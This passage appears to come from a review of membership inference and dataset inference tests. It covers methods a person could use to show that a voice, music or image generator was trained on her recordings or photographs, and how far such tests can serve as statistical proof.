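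The best evidence on larger training sets comes from models that generate music and sound effects. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, tested four of these models using their errors and other internal signals, which most outsiders couldn't obtain. On TANGO, which trained on 46,000 short clips, the best AUC was about 0.71, and the best tests identified 16–17% of the training clips at a 1% false-positive rate. On AudioLDM2, which trained on 29,500 hours, the best AUC was 0.55 and the best test identified 3.5%. AudioGen, which trained on about 4,000 hours, also reached only 0.55. The models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training-set size, but it fits the idea that each recording leaves less of a trace in a larger set.

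Weak evidence from many recordings can add up. Proboszcz and colleagues pooled the scores of a whole collection and compared them with the scores of an equally large collection that the developer hadn't used. They needed 20 samples to detect that a collection had been used to train TANGO, 300 for AudioLDM2 and 900 for AudioGen. They point out that few individual artists have so many samples. An audiobook narrator might, since 900 ten-second samples total two and a half hours. But she would have difficulty finding a comparison collection of similar recordings that the developer definitely didn't train on, and even then a pooled result might not count as proof.

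A small training set doesn't guarantee a detectable trace. Chow and colleagues trained MuseGAN, a music generator that produces notes instead of sound, for 200,000 rounds on 2,639 samples. Their membership inference tests, which try to tell whether a sample was in the training data, still did no better than guessing. One test compared pieces by the raw distance between their notes, which the researchers acknowledge may be a poor measure of musical similarity. They also cite earlier work in which membership inference was less successful on text-to-speech models than on image generators.

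### Earlier tests on recognition systems

Researchers tried speaker-level tests on recognition systems before they tried them on modern voice generators. In *The Audio Auditor*, Miao, Xue and colleagues (2019) tested speech recognition systems, which turn speech into text. They assumed that an outsider sees only the transcript, not the system's confidence in it. They compared the output with the correct transcript, counted missing and extra characters, and noted the length and speed of the speech. A classifier trained on a shadow model then used these measurements to judge whether the speaker had been in the training data, with an accuracy of up to 79%.

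Chen, Zhang and Song (2023), in *SLMIA-SR*, studied speaker recognition systems, which identify people by comparing voice embeddings. These systems are slightly better at matching a person's recordings, and at telling her apart from other people, if she was in their training data. Chen and colleagues developed 103 measurements of this effect. Using ten recordings per person, none from the training set, their test identified an average of 10.2% of the people in the training data, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. This showed that a person can test for her voice without the recordings the developer used.

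### When a test detects the dataset instead

Miao and colleagues also tried their test on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and reported an accuracy of 89.76%. Six of the 58 samples came from one iPhone owner, whom the researchers treated as a member although they couldn't confirm that Apple had trained on the owner's speech. The other 52 came from speakers in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Answering "non-member" every time would have been right in 52 of 58 cases, or 89.66%. Even a much better result would have been hard to interpret, because an iPhone owner's recordings differ from audiobook readings in many ways unrelated to Siri's training.

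In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how serious this problem can be. Audio language models take sound as input and answer questions about it in text. The researchers chose two with public training data, and took members from each dataset's official training part and non-members from its official test part. They then ran "blind" classifiers, which use the recordings but not the model.

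On LibriSpeech, a membership test could score well without detecting any effect of training, because the two parts of the dataset sound different. The test for one model, Audio Flamingo 3, had an AUC of 0.938, but a blind classifier that used only simple features such as pitch and loudness reached 0.998. On two datasets where the blind classifiers were close to guessing, the membership tests were too, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52.

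Dong and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models memorise a particular voice saying particular words. When they replaced the original recordings with synthetic speech of the same text, the remaining signal disappeared. The clearest drop was on VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches, where AUCs of 0.62 and 0.68 fell to about 0.5. But a blind classifier also reached 0.67 on VoxPopuli, and synthetic speech would also remove the acoustic differences behind that score. The membership scores correlated only weakly with the blind classifier's scores, which supports the researchers' explanation but does not prove it.

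A similar problem affects the most impressive result for music. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference*, report an accuracy of up to 98.6%. They described each track in words, had the music generator produce something from the description, and trained a classifier on the track and the output together. The members were all tracks from the generators' documented training data, while the non-members were all made by another AI system, Jam. Because the classifier received the track itself, it could have learned to distinguish Jam's music from the other tracks without using the generator's output.

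This explanation is plausible partly because the most successful version of the test described tracks by their low-level acoustic patterns, which are likely to contain traces of an AI generator. That version also reached 97.5% on AudioLDM2, which supports the explanation because Proboszcz and colleagues found almost nothing on the same model, although the two teams used different recordings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the signal may depend on how they made the non-members. Running the classifier on the tracks alone would measure that part.

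Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *AudioTrace* by choosing the fine-tuning recordings at random. They collected 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos published in 2026 and fine-tuned three older audio language models on 640 of them. Blind classifiers were right only 51–53% of the time. They also computed membership scores on two of the models before fine-tuning and found AUCs of about 0.5. Any auditor with access to the original public model could repeat this check.

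Sun and colleagues' test has the model write 30 questions about a recording, then answer them along with requests for a transcript and a description. The test measures how confident the model is in its answers. It had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.60 and found 6–10% of the recordings used in training, at a 5% false positive rate. When Sun and colleagues used the actual questions and answers from the fine-tuning data, the AUC rose to about 0.82 and the share found rose to more than 40%. Most of the detectable evidence depended on text that the developer had written and that the owner of a recording would never see.

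People testing a text-to-speech model have an advantage here, because the text paired with a recording in training is normally its transcript, which the speaker can write out herself. Small mistakes in the transcript don't necessarily ruin the test. When Cai and colleagues replaced half the important words with similar-sounding ones, the record-level AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.837.

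## Testing whether a face was in the training data

Tests for faces resemble those for voices, with two differences. A person testing an image generator usually has to guess the caption that went with her photograph in training, because a stranger or a program wrote it. The photograph also shows clothes, a room and perhaps other people, so a model can learn the picture without learning her face.

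### Signs of training in an image model

The most direct sign that a diffusion model was trained on a photograph is a low error when the model predicts noise that an auditor has added to the photograph. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which training images were easiest to distinguish from other images at step 100 on the noise scale, which typically has 1,000 steps. Below step 50, the picture is nearly intact and predicting the noise is too easy, while above step 300, too little of the picture is left.

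The auditor can also cover part of a face and see how closely the model restores it. To measure prediction errors, she needs at least grey-box access, meaning she can obtain the model's noise predictions for inputs she chooses. Most commercial services return only finished pictures, but she can still compare those with the original photograph, or type the person's name and see whose face appears.

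Some earlier tests looked for people rather than single pictures. In 2021 Ryan Webster and three colleagues studied generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, and showed that generated faces could match people in the training data without copying any one photograph. In 2024 Dominik Hintersdorf and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text. They gave it photographs of a person and a list of names. If it consistently matched the photographs to the right name, they took this as evidence that it had been trained on that person.

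### An identity-level test, step by step

Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, developed an identity-level test for diffusion models. The auditor needs the model's weights and several photographs of the person, which need not be the ones the developer used. She then takes five steps:

1. She covers random parts of each photograph.
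2. She adds noise and has the model remove it step by step.
3. At each step, she measures the distance between the original photograph and the model's reconstruction.
4. For each photograph, she computes the average of these errors and their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. She then averages both figures over all the photographs, which gives μ and σ.
5. She computes the score:

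score = e^−(μ + σ)

A score of at least 0.5 counts as a sign that the person's face was in the training data. For example, a μ of 0.35 and a σ of 0.10 give a score of 0.64, which meets the threshold, while a μ of 0.70 and a σ of 0.20 give 0.41, which doesn't.

The threshold is meaningful only if the errors are on a suitable scale, which the formula doesn't specify. A score of 0.5 requires μ + σ to be 0.69. For a colour picture 128 pixels square, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a total distance of 0.69 would mean a typical error of less than one brightness level out of 255. Vora and colleagues presumably rescaled the errors, so another auditor would have to find their own threshold. The score also doesn't account for how hard a photograph is to reconstruct. A portrait against a plain wall might score higher than a snapshot in a crowd, whether or not the model trained on either person.

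The researchers trained three kinds of diffusion model on two collections of faces. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, and CelebA has 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people. These are the results with eight photographs per person:

| Model | LFW accuracy | LFW AUC | CelebA accuracy | CelebA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85% | 0.80 | 76% | 0.72 |
| DDIM | 82% | 0.77 | 73% | 0.68 |
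| Latent diffusion | 92% | 0.90 | 78% | 0.74 |

With five photographs, the AUC for latent diffusion on LFW was about 0.85. Scores were lower on CelebA, which is consistent with the results for music, where membership tests did worse on models with larger training sets.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Vora and colleagues first write that they split the data by photograph, and later that they split it by person. Splitting by photograph would let the same person appear on both sides, so some of the "non-members" would have been in the training data. They also describe the results for DDIM as barely better than guessing, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.77. They don't report how many people the test finds at a 1% false positive rate.

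### GenAI Confessions and the STROLL pairs

*GenAI Confessions* (Bohacek and Farid, 2025) describes a record-level test that needs only black-box access. It uses image-to-image generation, in which the user supplies a starting picture, a caption and a strength between 0 and 1. At 0 the model returns the picture unchanged, and at 1 it generates an image from the caption alone.

The auditor uses the suspect photograph as the starting picture and generates ten images at each of six strengths. She uses DreamSim, a measure of how different two pictures look, to compare each image with the original, and keeps the smallest distance at each strength. A simple classifier then uses the six distances to predict whether the photograph was in the training data. If it was, the generated images should stay closer to it.

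To check this, Bohacek and Farid created STROLL, a set of 100 pairs of smartphone photographs of street scenes and objects around San Francisco Bay. The photographs in each pair have similar content, so a difference in subject shouldn't reveal which one was used in training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, on one photograph from each pair. At the lowest strength, the distances were almost the same for the photographs used in fine-tuning and those left out. At a strength of 0.6, the averages were 1.6 standard deviations apart, and at 0.8 and 1 they were 2.1 apart.

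The gap was just as large when the model ignored the starting picture, so much of the effect must come from the caption. When the researchers used a different caption from the training one, the gap at full strength fell to 1.5 standard deviations. The person in a photograph rarely knows its original caption, and so should expect the weaker result.

The classifier was right 85% of the time and found 74% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Each round of testing had only about 40 non-member examples, so one false positive would have made that rate 2.5%. Half of the non-members were pictures from DALL-E, another image generator, rather than photographs. Each training photograph also appeared twice, with different captions, so a random split could put it in both the classifier's training set and its test set.

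Bohacek and Farid then applied the classifier to 74 pictures from the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It was right 93% of the time and identified 90% of the training pictures at a 1% false positive rate. But the model could reproduce these pictures almost exactly, which makes them the easiest cases. Ten such pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator, showed the same pattern, but the classifier didn't work on them because Midjourney uses a different strength scale.

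### CopyMark and the trouble with earlier results

*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) identified two problems that had made many earlier tests look successful.

Researchers often tested over-trained models, which had gone through a small collection of pictures hundreds of times. One face generator was trained on 50,000 pictures 500 times each, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 went through about 600 million pictures once. That much repetition makes training pictures far easier to tell apart from other pictures than they would be in a large commercial model.

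The other problem was that the members and non-members came from different collections. For the face generator, the members came from CelebA-HQ and the non-members from FFHQ, another collection of faces. For Stable Diffusion, researchers had taken members from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and non-members from MS-COCO, a much smaller research collection. A test could do well by recognising which collection an image came from, as with Siri and the audiobook readings.

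Liang and You built CopyMark, a benchmark that includes both of these set-ups and three more realistic ones. For each set-up, they chose thresholds on 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members, then tested them on the same number of new pictures. The table shows the AUC of three tests that use the model's prediction errors. SecMI and PIA compare its predictions at different noise levels, and PFAMI measures how the error changes when the auditor alters the picture slightly.

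| Test | Face generator, over-trained and mismatched | Stable Diffusion 1.5, mismatched | Stable Diffusion 1.5, matched | Kohaku-XL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| PIA | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| PFAMI | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The three tests did about as well as guessing on Kohaku-XL, a model trained once on 5.2 million comic images, and on the matched Stable Diffusion set-up. At a 1% false positive rate, they found between 0.8% and 1.6% of members.

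The result for faces casts particular doubt on the earlier research. A blind classifier, which never used the generator, identified 99% of the CelebA-HQ members with 0.9% false positives, outperforming every membership test on the same data.

Liang and You also tested classifiers trained on the model's internal responses to each picture. These made no mistakes on the pictures used to train them. On new pictures for the matched Stable Diffusion set-up, the better one found 70% of members but wrongly flagged 27% of non-members, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of them. The blind classifier found 46% and wrongly flagged 39%, so the internal responses probably contain some information about membership, but hardly enough for an auditor to accuse anyone.

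The remaining set-up, which uses a model called CommonCanvas-XL, is less realistic than Liang and You suggest. They call its mismatch minor, but the blind classifier found 88% of members there with 16% false positives. Even so, the three tests based on prediction errors did little better than guessing.

### Results on large models since CopyMark

The best recent tests look at how a model responds to different captions. In November 2026, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, introduced LoFIT, which needs grey-box access. The auditor gives the model one noisy picture twice, with the original caption and with another one, and obtains two noise predictions. She then checks whether moving the first prediction slightly towards the second would reduce its error:

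v = (r · δ) ÷ |δ|

Here r is the original prediction minus the true noise, and δ is the second prediction minus the original one. If r is (3, 4) and δ is (−2, 0), v is −3, so a small move toward the second prediction would reduce the error. If δ is (0, 2), v is 4 and the move would increase it. Training has already fitted the model to the picture and caption pairs in its training set, so there should be less room for improvement on members. The auditor averages v over many captions and noise levels, and a higher average suggests membership.

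LoFIT reached an AUC of 0.978 on SD-XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures. It found 72% of the training pictures at a 1% false positive rate. Plain prediction error reached an AUC of only 0.514. But on the pretraining data of Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoFIT's AUC was 0.602, and it found 10% of the training pictures at a 5% false positive rate. People therefore have a much better chance of detecting that their photographs were used if the photographs were in a small fine-tuning set than if they were in the pretraining data.

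*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SD-MIA, a test that needs only finished pictures from the image model. A language model rewrites the photograph's caption, changing the wording, the style or some of the content. The auditor generates ten pictures from each version and measures how close the best matches come to the original photograph. If the image model trained on the photograph, the pictures should stay close to it even when the caption changes. If the auditor doesn't have the original caption, she can use a program to write one, but the results are slightly weaker.

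SD-MIA's AUC was between 0.66 and 0.67 on the pretraining data of four versions of Stable Diffusion, including 3.5. It found 14–18% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Cha and colleagues got a lower AUC, 0.571, when they ran SD-MIA on version 1.5. *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier black-box test that needs only a service that produces variations of a picture. That test did no better than guessing in Qi and colleagues' comparison.

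Qi and colleagues also report success on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. The pictures they treated as members came from LAION, but outsiders can't confirm that these companies trained on those pictures. The non-members were Flickr photographs from 2025 onwards. The researchers filtered the two groups until a classifier could barely tell them apart, which reduces the risk of a mismatch between the groups but doesn't establish which pictures were in the training data.

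None of these tests is specifically about people. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) comes closer, with a dataset of about six pictures each of 91 people who were supposedly in the training data and 100 who supposedly weren't. The pictures of the second group were uploaded recently, so a test might succeed just by recognising that the photographs are newer.

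### Typing in a name

A simpler test for well-known people is to prompt the model with only their name. If it repeatedly draws the right face, it almost certainly learned that face from pictures with the name attached, unless the service secretly adds a reference photograph or a description to the prompt.

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model had learned a person's face in training, without using a photograph of the person. They collected the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from the very famous to the obscure, and invented a similar name for each, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They generated four pictures per name and computed a face embedding for each picture. The four faces should look alike if the model learned the person's face; otherwise, it generates a different plausible face each time.

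The researchers measured this using dispersion, the average squared distance of the four embeddings from their mean. Dispersion is 0.15 when the four faces have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to one another, and 0.60 when the similarity is 0.2. Invented names averaged 0.58 on the base version of SD-XL. The researchers also checked whether a name's average face resembled those for other names, since a face the model made up is likely to be generic.

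Together, the two measures distinguished real from invented names with an AUC of 0.86 on SD-XL, and 0.95 for the more famous half. For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56 across four models, about what guessing would give. Even these people were well known enough to have a Wikipedia page. For a private person, a generic face is very weak evidence that her photographs weren't in the training data, because they could have been included with captions that never mentioned her name.

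### Pooling many photographs

Pooling can help with photographs as it did with music. In Dubiński and colleagues' method, Copyrighted Data Identification, the owner provides published pictures that she suspects the developer used, and a similar set that she never published. A trusted third party with access to the model computes several membership signals for every picture, including the model's prediction error at ten noise levels. A classifier learns from four fifths of the pictures to combine these signals into one score, then scores the remaining fifth. This repeats until every picture has a score.

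A statistical test then compares the two averages. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the model didn't train on the owner's pictures, implies that the published ones should not score higher. With n pictures in each set and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the test computes:

t = (average of published − average of unpublished) ÷ √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

A t of about 2.33 corresponds to a p-value of 0.01, so a gap at least this large would occur 1% of the time if the null hypothesis were true. t grows with the square root of n, the number of pictures in each set. If the averages are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, t is 0.7 with 100 pictures in each set and 2.2 with 1,000.

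The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many photographs an auditor would need. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both sets, that the photographs are independent, and that the developer used every suspect photograph.

| AUC for one photograph | Photographs in each set for a 50% chance of p < 0.01 | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 2,200 | 5,200 |
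| 0.55 | 340 | 820 |
| 0.60 | 85 | 200 |
| 0.67 | 30 | 70 |

Dubiński and colleagues needed 70 suspect pictures to test a model trained on COCO's 80,000 pictures, and about 2,000 for the hardest model trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million. In *CDI* (2024), the longer version with appendices, the average p-value for one ImageNet model was 0.8 with ten pictures, 0.07 with 100 and 0.000004 with 1,000. For one latent diffusion model, even with 1,000 pictures, the test would detect that the model had trained on them only 25% of the time at a 1% false positive rate.

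Qi and colleagues also pooled their black-box scores across sets of pictures. With 30 pictures per set, the AUC for telling sets used in training from sets that weren't rose above 0.95.

To check for false positives, Dubiński and colleagues ran their method on pictures the models had never trained on. They got average p-values of about 0.4, compared with the 0.5 expected from a perfectly calibrated test. These averages don't show how often the p-value fell below 0.01, which someone facing an accusation would want to know.

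### Doing without unpublished pictures

The unpublished set is the hardest thing for most people to provide. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, June 2026) replaces it with synthetic pictures. A different kind of image generator makes a variation of each suspect picture, and these variations serve as the non-members. The auditor also passes the suspect pictures through the same generator's compression and decompression stages, so that both sets contain similar digital artefacts.

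The method then estimates what share of the suspect pictures the developer used. Suppose half of all non-members score below some level and no members do. If 20% of the suspect pictures score below it, non-members must make up 40% of the set, so the developer used the other 60%. Real scores overlap more than this. Łapacz and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the share.

The average error on four autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, was 6–13 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and 10–23 points with 100. On the study's only diffusion model, the error was 22–28 points even with 1,000 pictures, compared with 7–10 points when the researchers used genuine non-members.

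They also left out the case in which the developer used none of the pictures, because methods such as Copyrighted Data Identification already address it. But those methods need unpublished pictures, which the new method is supposed to make unnecessary. If the new method estimated that a diffusion model had trained on 20% of someone's photographs, that person couldn't rule out that it had trained on none of them.

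### Whether one person has enough photographs

Many people have posted 30 photographs of themselves, and some have posted several hundred, but the test depends on how many the developer collected, which may be two or three. If only a fifth of the suspect photographs were in the training data, the gap between the averages shrinks to a fifth of its size and the auditor needs 25 times as many photographs. At an AUC of 0.60, that means more than 2,000 photographs instead of the 85 in the table.

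She also needs a fair comparison set. The unposted photographs on her phone differ from those she posted, because she chose the posted ones for their lighting, occasion or expression. Her older pictures may also come from a different camera and show a younger face. Any of these differences could shift the scores, as a change of microphone could for a voice. Synthetic variations may not solve this for faces, since a variation of a portrait may show a slightly different person, and Łapacz and colleagues tested their method only on ImageNet.

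Professional models and actors are in a better position because their photographers may have hundreds of unpublished frames from the same sessions as the published ones, with the same face, clothes and lighting. They would still need someone with access to the AI model's noise predictions to run Dubiński and colleagues' test.

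## When a membership test counts as proof

Suppose an actor finds someone with access to an image generator, and that person runs Dubiński and colleagues' test on her published photographs and gets a p-value of 0.01. She then has to convince others, perhaps a judge, that the developer used the photographs. The developer's lawyers will want to know how often the test gives such a result when a developer did not use the images tested. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can determine this rate for a large commercial model if the evidence is a membership test on ordinary data.

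### The missing models

A high membership score is convincing only if it would be unusual without training on the person's data. To make this precise, Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who has collected a dataset that includes a narrator's recordings and flips a coin to decide whether to delete them before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted them. This gives a definition of the false positive rate:

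false positive rate = probability that the test flags her recordings, if the developer trained the model without them

Training involves chance, so the same dataset can produce many slightly different models. Someone could measure the test's false positive rate directly by training 1,000 models on everything except her recordings and running the test on each one. If the test flagged her recordings as training data for seven of them, the rate would be 0.7%.

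Researchers can do this with their own small models, but an outsider can't do it with a commercial model. She doesn't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the developer trained the model. Even if she knew both, retraining a large model would cost far too much.

Auditors usually test other people's recordings instead. They find speakers whose recordings the developer can't have used, run the test on the one model that exists, and report the share of these speakers that the test flags. That share doesn't measure how often the test would flag the narrator on models trained without her.

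Zhang and colleagues use an extreme example to show how different these rates can be. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain recording still fit it very well, but models fit other people's recordings that well only if they trained on them. The false positive rate for that recording is actually 50%, but tests on other people's recordings would put it at zero. A milder version could easily happen with a real voice. Any good model might copy a newsreader with a standard accent and a studio microphone unusually well, even without training on her recordings, because many speakers in its training data sound like her.

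The substitution would be fair if the narrator were in effect a random draw from the comparison group, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Then, if the developer used nobody in the group, her recordings would be no more likely than anyone else's to get the highest score. Much of the dispute is about whether an auditor can find such a group after the model exists.

### Recordings to compare with

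Recordings made after the developer trained the model are the easiest to find, but they may also come from newer microphones, use different compression and mention recent events. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes such differences between sets of images as pervasive but often imperceptible. Even small differences can matter. In the voice experiments by Cai and colleagues, speakers in the training data scored only about 0.04 higher than other speakers, so a microphone that raised the score by 0.04 would have the same effect as being in the training data.

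*CleanScore* (2026) shows that a small mismatch between the two sets of data being compared can cause many false alarms. It concerns benchmarks, the question sets developers use to measure a model's abilities. An auditor compares a model's answers to public questions with its answers to newly written ones, because a model that trained on the public questions should do better on them. In simulations where the model had not trained on the public questions but the new ones were slightly harder, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so in more than two thirds of audits in the worst case.

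An auditor can reduce the mismatch by comparing recordings from just before the model's cutoff date, when the developer stopped collecting data, with recordings from just after it. If the cutoff was the end of March, a weekly podcaster could compare her March episodes with her April ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer may have collected podcasts a year before the official cutoff, in which case neither set was in the training data and the test would miss the older episodes that were. Some developers also add data after the official date. A person-level test counts the podcaster as a member if the developer used any recording of her, so she has to compare herself with other people instead of using her own later episodes as non-members.

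Unpublished takes of the same script avoid differences in date and microphone, but the narrator presumably published the best take. Publication can also change the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, fan fiction and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter. In the same way, a membership test might flag a famous advertisement because the training data included parodies of it, even if the developer had removed the original.

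### Statistical methods that need a fair comparison

Two groups of statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods that control the error rate when a fair comparison group is available. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, start by giving each suspect item a p-value:

p = (1 + number of known non-members that score at least as high) ÷ (number of known non-members + 1)

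With 999 known non-members, a photograph that outscores all of them has a p-value of 0.001. If three of them score at least as high, the p-value is 0.004.

A further step limits the expected share of false accusations in a list. Suppose an owner tests ten photographs and will accept a list in which, on average, 10% of the entries are false. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. If the smallest four are 0.004, 0.013, 0.021 and 0.038 and the rest are above 0.12, she can list four photographs, because only those four fall below their thresholds. Liu, Zeng and colleagues refine this procedure to find more of the true members.

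In one experiment with a target of 5% false listings, 4.94% of the listed items were wrongly listed as members, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method. But this experiment used WikiMIA, in which the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles about events from 2023 onwards. The non-members used to set the p-values therefore resembled the non-members under test. Someone whose older articles the developer never used would not have that advantage, because her articles would resemble the members.

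*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) also proves limits on false accusations when the known non-members are exchangeable with the suspect items, and calculates how much the error can grow when they aren't. One of its case studies uses scientific papers that a dataset's creators had set aside from training, which makes the comparison fair. Another compares books published up to 2021 with books from 2023, so publication dates could again explain a difference between the groups.

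These methods resolve part of Zhang and colleagues' objection. An auditor who has a fair comparison group can state an error rate without retraining a model. But the methods don't help the auditor find such a group, and a narrator who suspects a company of using her audiobooks probably won't have one.

### What controlled studies of voices can support

Person-level tests work well in experiments, which is the strongest evidence against Zhang and colleagues' pessimism. Cai and colleagues write that an auditor with fewer than ten public recordings of someone can "reliably determine" whether a developer used that person's voice for fine-tuning. This fairly describes their results, but they had fine-tuned the models themselves, they knew who was in the training data, and everyone had made similar recordings. Zhang and colleagues accept that such experiments can establish a low false positive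 rate, but only for the models, datasets and people tested.

A threshold set on a weaker model could flag nearly every speaker when applied to a better one, because a better model copies everybody more closely. Transfer is most plausible when both models started from the same public model, the developers adjusted the same parts of it for a similar number of steps, and the new speaker resembles the earlier ones in accent and equipment. Cai and colleagues' record-level test succeeded with this kind of transfer, from a shadow model to the model under test, but both models had the same starting point and training procedure, and the speakers came from the same collection.

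If a company fine-tuned a known public model on a narrator's audiobooks, the public version can supply part of the missing comparison because it lacks that fine-tuning. The narrator can run the test on both versions, as Niu and colleagues do for text. A high score on both suggests that her voice is easy to copy or that the public model was already trained on it. If she scores like other speakers on the public version but far above them on the company's, her microphone is a less likely explanation. But the company might have fine-tuned on other Scottish narrators, which could also raise her score.

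She could address this by fine-tuning the public model herself on similar speakers, leaving herself out. Fine-tuning Alania-2 on one voice takes about two minutes of computing, so she could make 200 such models in less than seven hours. If the test didn't flag her in any of them, she could be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below about 1.5% for models made this way. The result would apply to the company's model only if she had guessed its speakers and training procedure fairly well.

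*SpectralCanary* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for pictures. In each setting, the researchers fine-tuned an image generator once with the protected data and once without it, then gave both versions the same prompts. They used 300 scores from the version without the protected data as a reference. But all 300 came from one model, so they measure how much scores vary between pictures, not between training runs.

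Retraining is therefore feasible for some fine-tuned models, which weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument in those cases, but the argument remains strong for pretraining. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) also cites research in which membership tests did barely better than guessing on large models trained on large datasets.

### Sound-alikes, relatives and twins

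An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for the people who most resemble someone in the training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine a trial in which an auditor presents a list of pictures that a company supposedly trained on, along with evidence that the test rarely flags non-members. The company then finds similar pictures that it certainly didn't use. If the test flags many of those too, the judge dismisses the case.

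Rezaei and Liu ran membership tests on small image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. For each picture a test had flagged as training data, they used the classifier's embeddings to find the nearest pictures in the same category from a larger public collection. The three strongest tests wrongly flagged these neighbours between 3 and 1,842 times as often as ordinary non-members. In the most extreme case, the rate rose from 0.003% to about 5%. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can detect that a model has memorised a group of similar pictures, but can't reliably identify which of them were in the training data.

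They see this as encouraging for person-level tests. An auditor can establish that the developer used a person's face without knowing which photographs it used, but only if every photograph in the group shows her and nobody else.

If a company fine-tunes a model on a woman's audiobook recordings and it learns to reproduce her voice closely, it may also copy her similar-sounding sister unusually well, and a speaker-level test could flag both. Identical twins are probably the hardest case for faces. Rezaei and Liu didn't test voices or faces, so their experiments give no estimate of how often this would happen.

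Sound-alikes could make a positive membership test much weaker evidence. If a test that finds 85% of members wrongly flags 30% of sound-alikes instead of 1%, its likelihood ratio falls from 85 to 2.8. If Google did train NotebookLM's host on a professional actor who sounds like David Greene, a test on Greene's recordings might come out positive because of the actor. To check for this, an auditor would have to test several other people who sound just as much like the host.

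*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that finding a training record that matches everything someone knows about his neighbour, such as age and postcode, doesn't prove that the record is the neighbour's unless the data covers the whole population. A voice embedding is also a set of characteristics that several people may share. Other evidence can rule some of them out. For example, if only one of two twins has ever published photographs, a positive result probably concerns her. Rezaei and Liu recommend using membership tests as a reason to look for further evidence, not as proof on their own.

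### Random canaries and the rank test

A canary is a piece of data that someone publishes to test later whether a model trained on it. Zhang and colleagues' objection does not apply if the owner prepares her own comparison data before publication and chooses at random what to publish.

A narrator could end her audiobooks with a three-digit code. She records each digit separately so she can assemble any of the 1,000 possible codes. She draws one at random, say 412, adds it to all her audiobooks and keeps the other 999 private. When a company releases a model, she runs a record-level test on all 1,000 versions and ranks them by score.

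If the company didn't train on her audiobooks, the model was made without any influence from her draw. It may still have quirks, and perhaps it reproduces the word "seven" especially well. Whatever the reason, the 1,000 versions end up in some order, and her random draw was equally likely to pick any place in that order. The chance that the published code comes first is therefore 1 in 1,000. More generally:

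false positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of versions

Here k is the lowest rank she will accept as evidence. If she accepts any rank in the top ten, the false positive rate is at most 1%. *RepoMark* (2025) proves the same result for computer code with randomly chosen variable names.

She doesn't need a second model or a comparison group of other people. A poor membership test makes a true positive less likely but doesn't raise the false positive rate. In the extreme example of a model that happens to fit one recording very well, she would now make a false accusation only if she had drawn that exact version.

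The calculation depends on how she runs the test. She must draw the code at random and be able to prove later which one she drew, for example by depositing a sealed record with a notary. She must also choose the scoring method in advance. If she tried 20 methods and reported only the best result, the chance of reaching the top ten by luck could be as high as 20%. The code should mean nothing to anyone else, so that publishing it doesn't affect what other people write or record. If someone reposts her audiobook with the code still in it and a company trains on the copy, a positive result still correctly shows that the company trained on her voice, but not where it got the recording.

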